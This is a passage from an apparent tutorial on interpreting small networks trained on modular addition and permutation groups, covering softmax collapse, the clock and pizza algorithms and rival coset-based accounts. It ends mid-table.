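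As the logits grow, rounding eventually affects the loss. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, adds the right answer's contribution, scaled to 1, to the much smaller contributions of the wrong answers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of the right answer is then 1, its loss is 0, and the gradient that would raise its logit vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

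Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on small networks without attention that learned addition modulo 113 with no weight decay. Networks trained on larger shares of the table began to generalise but stopped when the collapse set in, which happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit arithmetic. Those trained on 40% of the pairs collapsed before making any progress on unseen pairs, which looked like an ordinary failure to grok. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential function in softmax with one that grows linearly, so that the numbers to be added differ less in size. With this change, the network grokked on 40% of the pairs without regularisation.

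When Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that only scales the logits, the network generalised quickly, without the usual period of overfitting. When they encoded each number as a random string of 14 binary digits instead of as a separate symbol, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. Both results fit the view that the delay before generalisation depends on how easily a network can memorise the training data and then keep lowering its loss without generalising.

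These experiments also limit the usefulness of one of the four progress measures, the sum of squared weights. In the network that grokked with the altered softmax, the total size of the weights rose substantially during training. A fall in the sum therefore indicates that weight decay is acting, and a network can generalise without such a fall.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) keeps the usual loss but rearranges the calculation so that the computer never adds the small number to 1. The paper defines the margin as the right answer's lead over all the wrong answers combined. The standard calculation fails when the margin exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic or 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. The finished modulus-113 network, with a loss of 0.00000024, has a typical margin of about 15, just below the 32-bit limit.

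The same rounding error explains the spikes in training loss that researchers call slingshots, which some had proposed as a cause of grokking. The usual training method, AdamW, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. While the gradients round to zero, that average shrinks towards zero. When weight decay pulls a few examples back below the threshold, their gradients return, and AdamW divides them by a very small number and takes a huge step. Nanda and colleagues saw slingshots in two-layer transformers and could produce them in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss. Most of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots.

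With the corrected calculation, the spikes disappeared. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, Barron and colleagues report that networks grokked faster for all five seeds and reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with an average of 94% for the standard calculation. Without weight decay, they used a harder task, a² + b² modulo 97. The standard network reached 61% on unseen pairs, hit the threshold at around step 1,250 and fell to 23%, while the corrected one kept improving to 85%. Rounding therefore caused much of the lost accuracy, but removing it did not make this network generalise completely.

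Rounding error explains fairly well why Gromov's results differ from those of Nanda and colleagues. Gromov's squared-error loss gives each logit a fixed target, so raising the logits past it increases the loss, and the calculation involves no exponentials. The loss that Nanda and colleagues used keeps falling as the logits grow. They computed it in 64-bit precision, which would have delayed a collapse without ruling it out, and Prieto and colleagues found that this precision was not enough when training on 40% of the pairs. Collapse is therefore a plausible reason why the modulus-113 transformer never grokked without regularisation when trained on 30% of the pairs, but confirming this would require measuring the margins in that run.

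Rounding does not explain ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the general method stops using it after the training set shrinks. To explain it, we need a reason why training favors one working method over another. With weight decay, efficiency is such a reason. In networks that grok while their weights grow, something else must favor one method, and neither Varma and colleagues nor Prieto and colleagues identify it.

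## The clock and the pizza: two solutions to the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two slightly different networks on the same modular addition task and found that they work in different ways. Both represent numbers as points on a circle. One uses what the paper calls the clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers, as Nanda and colleagues had described. The other uses the pizza algorithm, which finds the sum from the midpoint of the two points.

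Both have the same layers and layer sizes as the modulus-113 network, but the modulus is 59, and they give their answer at the second number, without an equals sign. Zhong and colleagues trained them on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 2. Model B has ordinary attention, with weights that depend on a and b. In Model A every attention weight is fixed at 1, so the heads simply add what they copy from the two numbers. Both networks answer every pair correctly. Model A is the pizza network and Model B is the clock network. (One sentence of the paper swaps these labels, against its own measurements.)

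### Adding by midpoints

Both networks start by placing the numbers on circles. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, 7 and 9, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, with the midpoint of 12 and 4 closer to the centre. The midpoints of the other two lie in the direction of 8, so all four are on the line that joins 2 and 8 through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the points closest to it form two opposite slices of the disc, which is why this is called the pizza algorithm.

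The algebra uses the identities for sums of cosines and sines. Writing w for w_k, the midpoint is

½ (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The last bracket is a point at distance 1 from the centre, so the midpoint lies at distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The midpoint's angle is w(a + b)/2, plus half a turn if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative. The answer depends on the full angle w(a + b), so the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling also removes the ambiguity of half a turn, because half a turn becomes a whole one. For example, 2 and 8 are half a turn apart on a clock face, and doubling them gives 4 and 16, which is also 4.

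Absolute values can do the doubling, because for any angle t

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Both sides are 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and they never differ by more than 0.17. With t = w(a + b)/2, the network can therefore take the size of the midpoint's horizontal coordinate and subtract the size of its vertical one:

X = ½ |cos wa + cos wb| − ½ |sin wa + sin wb| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)).

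Repeating the calculation with 45 degrees subtracted from both input angles gives a number Y, which approximates |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin(w(a + b)). The output weights then compare the two with each candidate c, as in the clock algorithm:

X cos wc + Y sin wc ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

A pair of ReLU neurons computes an absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so eight neurons would be enough for one circle, but trained networks use more. Zhong and colleagues analyzed a related network with no attention and two hidden layers, and found 44 neurons in its first hidden layer that served one circle. When they fed these neurons the points of a circle at every angle t, the weighted sum of the outputs closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), a wave at twice the angle. The integral that Yip and colleagues derived explains why this many neurons together produce this wave.

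The clock algorithm multiplies sines and cosines of a by sines and cosines of b, which attention can do because its weights depend on the inputs. The pizza algorithm needs only an average and some absolute values, so it can work in a network whose attention is constant.

The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| doesn't depend on how the neurons double the angle. Zhong and colleagues proved that any weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that treats x and y alike equals cos((x − y)/2) times some function of x + y. If a neuron receives a and b through equal weights, its input therefore shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza algorithm by the pattern in the scores rather than by a particular circuit.

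### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

The method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. All six pairs of opposite numbers have this midpoint, and each pair has a different sum.

With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle. But for p = 59, the midpoint of the two most distant positions is only 2.7% of the radius from the centre, and the scores from that circle shrink to 2.7% of their full size.

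Using several circles largely solves the problem, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually closer together at another. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17, as are numbers that differ by 10 at frequency 3 and numbers that differ by 2 at frequency 44. The table gives the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| for these differences.

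| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

In each row at least one circle still gives a usable score. Zhong and colleagues checked how much this matters by keeping only part of the embedding. Model A got 32.8% of the sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with all three, although the paper elsewhere gives 99.7% for the same three circles. Model B got every sum right with its three main circles.

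Model A also has three weaker circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. If w is still the angle for the main frequency, the midpoint on the doubled circle is

cos(w(a − b)) · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))).

This already contains the full angle w(a + b), so the network needs no absolute values here. If a and b are opposite on the main circle, the factor cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, where its magnitude is largest. The network only has to reverse the sign, which adds −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score of c. When Zhong and colleagues kept one accompanying circle at a time, this formula explained between 97.2% and 97.7% of the variance in the logits. Yip and colleagues found the same correction in neurons with a second wave at twice their main frequency.

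The correction hardly matters in the finished Model A. The three accompanying circles alone give 16.7% accuracy, and removing them lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. It mattered a little more early in training. After 600 epochs of a run with constant attention, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to cover the weak spots and that weight decay later prunes them.

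That conjecture may also explain why the correction is so much stronger in Yip and colleagues' networks. They trained with a weight decay of 0.01, which is 200 times weaker than Zhong and colleagues' and would prune much less. Training both kinds of network at the same weight decay would test this.

### Two formulas for the scores

At a single frequency, the two algorithms give candidate c these scores:

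clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, c = a + b, the shared cosine equals 1, so the clock formula gives every pair the same score. The pizza formula gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which varies with a − b. A researcher can test for this dependence by arranging the right answers' scores in a grid with a row for each value of a − b and a column for each value of a + b. Model A's grid has horizontal stripes, because the scores within a row are nearly equal, and Model B's grid has none.

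The contrast is clearer with one circle at a time. In a test they call circle isolation, Zhong and colleagues replaced the embedding with its projection onto the plane of a single circle and left the rest of the network unchanged. Model A then got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Model B's scores did vary with a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that its output weights compare the sum with the candidate answers imperfectly when only one circle is left.

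They also fitted both formulas to all 205,379 logits of Model A, again with one circle at a time.

| Frequency of the circle | FVE, clock formula | FVE, pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The clock and pizza formulas overlap heavily, so a 75% fit to the clock formula is weak evidence that a network uses it. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in the pizza formula averages 0.64, so the pizza's scores contain a clock wave of that amplitude, which accounts for 81% of their variance. Another 18% comes from waves that peak at c = 2a and c = 2b, the false peaks that also appeared in He and colleagues' network with shared input weights. A student who fits the clock formula to a network should therefore fit the pizza formula as well and compare the two.

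### Two measures for sorting networks

To sort hundreds of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned these observations into two numbers.

**Gradient symmetricity** measures how similarly a network treats its two inputs, a and b. The gradient of the logit for an answer c with respect to the embedding of a is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the logit fastest. The cosine similarity between this gradient and the corresponding one for b is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this similarity over a sample of triples (a, b, c), and Zhong and colleagues used 100 triples.

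A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1, because changing either embedding has the same effect. Under the clock formula, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b. The gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

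**Distance irrelevance** measures how little the scores of the right answers depend on a − b. The researcher groups the pairs by their difference, computes the standard deviation of the scores within each group, averages these and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation at a fixed difference) / (overall standard deviation).

If the difference completely determines the score, as in the pizza formula, the scores within a group are equal and the result is 0. The name is easy to misread, because a low value means the difference matters a great deal. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for pizza networks and 0.4 to 1 for clock networks. They used a cut-off of 0.6 to separate the two in their plots.

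| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Model A falls slightly short of perfect symmetry because a skip connection passes the embedding of b around the attention layer, so b reaches the neurons a little more strongly than a. Model B's 33% is well below Model A's value but well above the 0% of a pure clock. Some symmetry is expected because ordinary attention also delivers part of its signal as a plain average of the two numbers.

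Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a pizza, and use a gradient symmetricity close to 1 to rule out a clock. Across their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had a symmetricity close to 1.

High distance irrelevance is weaker evidence for a clock. A perfect clock would give every right answer the same score, so both standard deviations would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. In a real network, the measure describes the remaining variation, and a high value means only that this variation depends little on a − b, so a grid of random numbers would also score close to 1.

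### Turning attention up and down

Models A and B are the two ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting α, the attention rate, and replaced each head's attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a table of ones. An attention rate of 1 gives ordinary attention, and 0 gives constant attention. At 0.5, a head that would have given a a weight of 0.9 and b a weight of 0.1 gives them 0.95 and 0.55 instead, so it still favours a, but less strongly. (Yip and colleagues describe the scale the wrong way round, with constant attention at 1, which can confuse a student who reads both papers.)

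"The Clock and the Pizza" reports results from many one-layer networks of width 128 (the number of values representing each token), with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. Among the networks with circular embeddings, the pizza algorithm dominated at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a clear transition between them. Another set of runs also varied the width from 32 to 512. The boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they learned the clock algorithm.

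Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the relative strength of the linear and attention layers. Widening a network makes the linear layers more capable, because they work with longer lists of numbers, but an attention weight remains a single number. If so, a wide enough network should learn the pizza solution even with ordinary attention. They trained networks of width 1,024 at an attention rate of 1 and, after several tries, obtained one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Ordinary attention therefore does not guarantee a clock, although the need for several tries suggests that the pizza is not the usual outcome even at this width.

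The transition is also gradual enough that some circles in a network can work as clocks while others work as pizzas. The algorithm can change during training too. In one run with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then slowly faded, so a student who measures an early checkpoint could misclassify the finished network.

Zhong and colleagues saw similar results when they replaced ReLU with GELU, added an equals sign after the two numbers, or gave the first and second numbers separate embeddings. In one pizza network with separate embeddings, the two circles were slightly rotated relative to each other, so the scores peaked at a particular nonzero difference instead of at a = b. Distance irrelevance still detects such a network, because the metric does not depend on which difference has the highest scores.

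### Networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues left most of the networks they trained out of their plots of the boundary between clock and pizza. They included only networks with circular embeddings, which they identified with a third measure, circularity. To compute it, they took the four strongest principal components of the embedding, found the share of each component's variance that belongs to its strongest single wave, and averaged the four shares. The cut-off for a circular network was 99.5%, and Models A and B score about 99.8%.

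Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that added perfectly passed this test. With more layers the share was much smaller:

| Layers | Networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

In some of the other networks, the numbers lie along a line in the strongest component. In others, they trace three-dimensional loops that resemble Lissajous curves, the paths of a point that oscillates at different frequencies in different directions. Zhong and colleagues did not analyze these networks and left them to later work. They found non-circular networks more often when the models had more layers and when the attention rate was low. The clock and the pizza are therefore the main solutions among networks with circular embeddings, but the experiment does not show how common they are among all networks that learn to add.

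The percentages may still overstate how common the other solutions are. Principal component analysis mixes waves when several frequencies are about equally strong, which hid the circles in *Grokking on modular addition*. Such a network could fail the test even though it adds with waves. Taking a Fourier transform of the embedding and counting the frequencies that hold most of its variance would separate these cases from networks that don't use waves.

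The solution a network learns also depends on how the two numbers enter it. Zhong and colleagues trained small networks without attention. Some added the two embeddings, and others placed them side by side so that each number had its own weights. Networks that added the embeddings and had two hidden layers were the most pizza-like. Those with the embeddings side by side were more likely to be non-circular and had very high distance irrelevance. This fits Gromov's analysis, in which separate weights let the false peaks at 2a and 2b cancel.

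### Changing the learning rule

Besides architecture, the learning rule could influence which solution a network learns. This rule consists of an algorithm, usually backpropagation, that uses errors on the training examples to compute a learning signal for each weight, and an optimiser, such as Adam, that converts the signals into weight updates. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule in networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons that learn addition modulo 31 from 60% of the pairs.

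The learning rule changed how many neurons the network used. With backpropagation and Adam, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up almost unused. Sager and colleagues summarise this with an effective neuron count, (Σ s)² / Σ s², where s is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. The count would be 256 if all sizes were equal, but it was about 154. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong signal, the count rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

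Weight decay explains the difference. Sager and colleagues add a decay term to the gradient before Adam processes it. If a neuron's learning signal is weak compared with that term, the update mostly shrinks the neuron's weights, and the neuron stops contributing. Adjusting only the decay term for each neuron had the same effect on the number of neurons used as equalising the signals. Of the eight other optimisers they tried, only Nero, which normalises each neuron's gradient separately, also led the network to use nearly all its neurons.

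Sager and colleagues could remove 62% of the neurons from the concentrated network, starting with the smallest, before test accuracy fell below 90%, compared with 20% for the evenly spread one. The concentrated network also learned subtraction afterwards in 640 epochs instead of 1,540, largely by using its idle neurons. But the evenly spread network lost less accuracy when neurons were deleted at random.

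To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Sager and colleagues computed distance irrelevance for every learning rule that led to grokking. The values were all above 0.97, so none of the networks uses the pizza algorithm. They also used artificial scores to show that a single fit can mislead. The clock formula explained 81% of the variance in pure pizza scores, and the pizza formula explained 81% in pure clock scores. A better test is how much adding the pizza formula improves the fit of the clock formula. Adding it raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for artificial pizza scores, but by at most 0.12 points for the trained networks.

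The evidence that all these networks use the clock formula is less complete. Random variation would also produce a value of about 0.98 in a 31 by 31 grid. The waves of a + b − c explain 57% of the variance in the logits of the standard network and 42% in the network with equalised signals. They are still enough to do the task, because when Sager and colleagues fitted them on the training pairs alone, the fitted formula gave the right answer for every unseen pair.

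The networks were also unlikely to learn the pizza solution to begin with, because they have separate input weights for a and b, like the side-by-side networks of Zhong and colleagues. The result shows that changing the learning rule doesn't make this kind of network learn the pizza solution. A stricter test would use a transformer with an attention rate near the boundary between the clock and the pizza, where small changes are known to affect which solution the network learns.

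The study gives students a reason to be careful when interpreting neuron counts, because the number of neurons that carry a frequency depends partly on the optimiser and the form of weight decay, as well as the task. The effect is probably small in the modulus-113 network, which was trained with AdamW. AdamW applies weight decay directly to the weights, and in Sager and colleagues' networks it left the effective neuron count at 91% of the layer.

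### How to tell which solution a network uses

A student with a trained network can run all these tests on the full addition table. The first check is whether the embedding is concentrated on a few frequencies, which the Fourier transform shows more reliably than principal components. The student then sorts the scores of the right answers by a − b to compute distance irrelevance, and samples about 100 triples for gradient symmetricity. The two values together suggest how to proceed:

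| Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity | Likely solution |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Close to 1 | Pizza |
| High | Well below 1 | Clock, or a mixture of clock and pizza |
| High | Close to 1 | Possibly a pizza with a strong correction at doubled frequencies |

The last row probably describes the networks of Yip and colleagues. Their constant attention makes the gradients nearly symmetric, while the correction removes most of the logits' dependence on a − b. Isolating one circle at a time would settle such a case, because it removes the doubled frequency that supplies the correction. The student can then fit both formulas to the remaining logits, as Zhong and colleagues did.

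Inspecting only the neurons' inputs is not enough. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons with the same frequency in one pizza and one clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, the points formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close together. Both this paper and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) conclude that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm.

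The modulus-113 network that students receive has ordinary attention and the same width as Model B, so a clock is the natural first guess. The clock formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with about 81% expected for a pure pizza. This fit supports the guess but does not show how the neurons produce the logits. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, where attention supplies no products of waves, the neurons probably start from midpoints, as in a pizza, and some correction then removes most of the dependence on a − b.

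Circle isolation can test this account. If a student keeps only frequency 14 in the embedding, the attention weights should stay close to one half, because no head uses that frequency. The scores of the right answers should then rise and fall with a − b. With only frequency 35 or 52, attention still multiplies, and the scores should depend much less on a − b.

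## Rival explanations of the same networks

The claim that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm is one of several challenges to published explanations of small networks. Researchers have also revised explanations of networks that combine permutations and networks that multiply modulo a prime. Some of the original explanations had fitted the logits closely and survived ablations.

### Addition by approximate cosets

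McCracken and colleagues build their account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result from number theory. It applies when the modulus is a product of smaller numbers with no common factor, such as 6 = 2 × 3. A number's remainders after division by 2 and by 3 then determine its remainder after division by 6. For example, a sum that leaves 1 after division by 2 must be 1, 3 or 5 modulo 6. If it also leaves 2 after division by 3, it must be 2 or 5, and only 5 is in both sets. Mathematicians call sets like {1, 3, 5} and {2, 5} cosets. All members of a coset leave the same remainder after division by some factor of the modulus.

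A cosine wave can pick out a coset. Modulo 6, for example, the cosine of frequency 2 is 1 at 0 and 3 and −0.5 at the other four numbers, so a ReLU neuron that receives it responds only to the coset {0, 3}.

When the modulus is prime, the only cosets are single numbers and the set of all numbers. Modulo 7, the cosine of frequency 2 is 1 at 0, 0.62 at 3 and 4, and negative at 1, 2, 5 and 6. A neuron that receives it responds to {3, 0, 4}, and most strongly to 0. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Its members are neighbours on the circle of that frequency, but they are not equivalent. Neighbours on this circle are 4 apart, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves 1 after division by 7. An approximate coset contains a starting number and the numbers within a few steps of that size in each direction.

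The earlier example worked by hand, 5 + 4 modulo 7, shows how such sets can identify an answer. The candidates with positive scores were 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1; 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2; and 0, 2 and 4 at frequency 3. Only the right answer, 2, is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues argue that trained networks add in this way, a method they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They present it as a general scheme that clocks and pizzas implement with different circuits.

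They tested it on fully connected networks and on transformers with constant or ordinary attention, all with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. Across most training settings, they could replace the neurons with these fitted waves without lowering accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they also needed waves of a + b.

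The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the network uses m frequencies, chosen at random, each with strength 1. McCracken and colleagues proved that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead above 0.4. The number needed grows with the logarithm of p, so six are enough for a modulus ten times as large. The number of frequencies in trained networks also closely followed a logarithmic curve, for both prime and composite moduli. But the guarantee is weak. The five frequencies of the modulus-113 network would give a lead of 2.41 at equal strength, and the formula guarantees an even chance of an equally large lead per frequency only with eleven frequencies. Either the bound is loose or training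 chooses better frequencies than chance would.

McCracken and colleagues also found that fully connected networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every frequency. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a few. They don't know why, but the result fits the earlier suggestion that a penalty on squared weights favours a few strong waves in such networks.

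The approximate cosets are weaker evidence than they appear. Any wave is positive on a run of neighbouring positions, so a neuron tuned to a wave must respond to an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem. They first expected networks with composite moduli to use exact cosets, but many networks learned only one frequency with exact cosets alongside others that had none. They then widened the definition to one that almost any network using waves would meet. Their result for modulus 66 is more informative, because networks of every design learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than others, and neither the clock formula nor the pizza formula gives a reason to expect that preference.

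### From a torus to a circle

In December 2025 Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made a more geometric case for treating the networks as the same. At one frequency, a pair (a, b) corresponds to two positions, one on a circle for a and one on a circle for b. All such pairs together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, on which a runs round the ring and b runs round its cross-section. Adding the two angles sends each point of the torus to a point on a single circle:

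(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃),

where x₁ and x₂ are the cosine and sine for a, and x₃ and x₄ are those for b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all the networks compute this one map in stages and differ only in the shapes they pass through on the way.

The shape at the neurons' inputs depends on the phases. A neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). If φ = ψ in every neuron of a group, the input is

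(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The whole group then depends on only two numbers, the coordinates of the midpoint (up to scale), and the inputs form a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group depends on all four sines and cosines, and its inputs form a torus. The neurons cannot receive the clock's point, (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)), as input in either case.

To find out which case occurs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs with a modulus of 59. Two designs were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention; one added the two embeddings and the other concatenated them. For each neuron, they found the pair (a, b) that activates it most, which has a = b when the phases are equal. They compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions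 that is zero when they are identical.

| Designs compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 |

The two transformers are by far the closest pair, though the difference between them is statistically significant. A second test counted holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds for each design and depth. A disc has no hole, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops around an enclosed space. In the first layer, both transformers and the networks with added embeddings mostly formed discs, while the networks with side-by-side embeddings formed a torus. From the second layer on, the transformers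 and the networks with added embeddings formed either discs or circles, while those with side-by-side embeddings formed circles. Some logits also appeared to form discs, but in every case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

Zhong and colleagues could answer that they identified the pizza by its scores, not by its neurons' inputs. A disc at those inputs does not remove the difference they found when they isolated single circles. The two sets of networks also may not be directly comparable, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs, compared with 80% for Zhong and colleagues, and used different optimiser settings.

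The newer measurements are also consistent with a difference between the two transformers. Where Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100 triples to compute gradient symmetricity, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used all 205,379. They stress that the two transformers' values overlap, so the measure does not always distinguish the two designs. The discrepancy between the two distributions is 0.775, which they label a very strong difference, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. A discrepancy of 0.775 is compatible with overlap, but it does not support their statement that the transformers are very close on every metric.

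They also concede in an appendix that ordinary attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. In these transformers, some first-layer neurons receive a wave of a + b as well as the separate waves in a and b. The clock needs attention to produce this a + b wave. The modulus-113 network shows the same mixture, with attention multiplying waves at only two of its five frequencies.

Whether the two networks use one algorithm therefore depends on the level at which one describes them.

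| Level of description | Comparison of clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Map from two positions on a circle to the position of the sum | The same, as in any network that adds with waves |
| Inputs to the first layer of neurons | Nearly the same, mostly a disc of midpoints |
| Attention | Different, because only the clock's weights depend on a and b |
| Scores of the right answers | Different in the two networks of Zhong and colleagues, with overlapping ranges across many networks |

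McCracken and colleagues make a related point using the levels of analysis of the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, while Zhong and colleagues use it for the circuit at one frequency, so part of the dispute is over that word. The rest is about measurable quantities, where the evidence favours a modest version of the newer claim, in which the first-layer neurons of both kinds of network depend mainly on midpoints and attention changes the result by an amount that varies from network to network.

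### Permutations as matrices

The second dispute concerns a harder task, combining two permutations of five objects. A permutation rearranges the objects, and doing one and then another gives a third permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the full table of input pairs has 14,400 cells. Unlike in addition, the result depends on the order of the two inputs.

Permutations and modular addition both form groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third and can always be undone. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for all groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. For modular addition, the matrix of a number a is a rotation by the angle wa, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles.

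With ρ(a) for the matrix of a, the algorithm has these steps:

1. The embedding looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the right answer.
3. The output weights score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. A rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so on modular addition the algorithm gives c a score of 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock formula.

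Chughtai and colleagues trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer on permutations of five objects and looked for the same kinds of evidence that Nanda and colleagues had found for addition. The logits matched the traces of two representations. One is the sign, which is +1 for a permutation that amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The other, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the loss fell by 70% when only this part of the logits remained. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 1 for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices. In ablations, the network needed the parts that the algorithm predicts and worked without the rest.

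### Permutations as cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found that each input's contribution to a neuron before the ReLU took only a few distinct values, and that all permutations in the same coset gave the same value. For five objects, one such coset contains the 24 permutations that send object 5 to place 1.

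Suppose a neuron has to test whether a combined permutation sends object 5 to place 1. The permutation applied first sends object 5 to some place i, and the one applied second sends the object in some place j to place 1. The combination sends object 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron's weights encode both places as numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for i, from the permutation applied first | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
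| Value for j, from the permutation applied second | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two values add up to zero when i = j and to something else otherwise. ReLU discards the negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with all the signs reversed. The two neurons' outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only for combinations inside the coset. Each pair of neurons rules out candidates, and the 25 possible tests, one for each pairing of object and place, together identify every permutation.

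Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six, and found some concentration on cosets in over 99.2% of the neurons. Removing the neurons that showed none left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two. Other interventions tested details of the account, and the results below are averages over the 128 networks.

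| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
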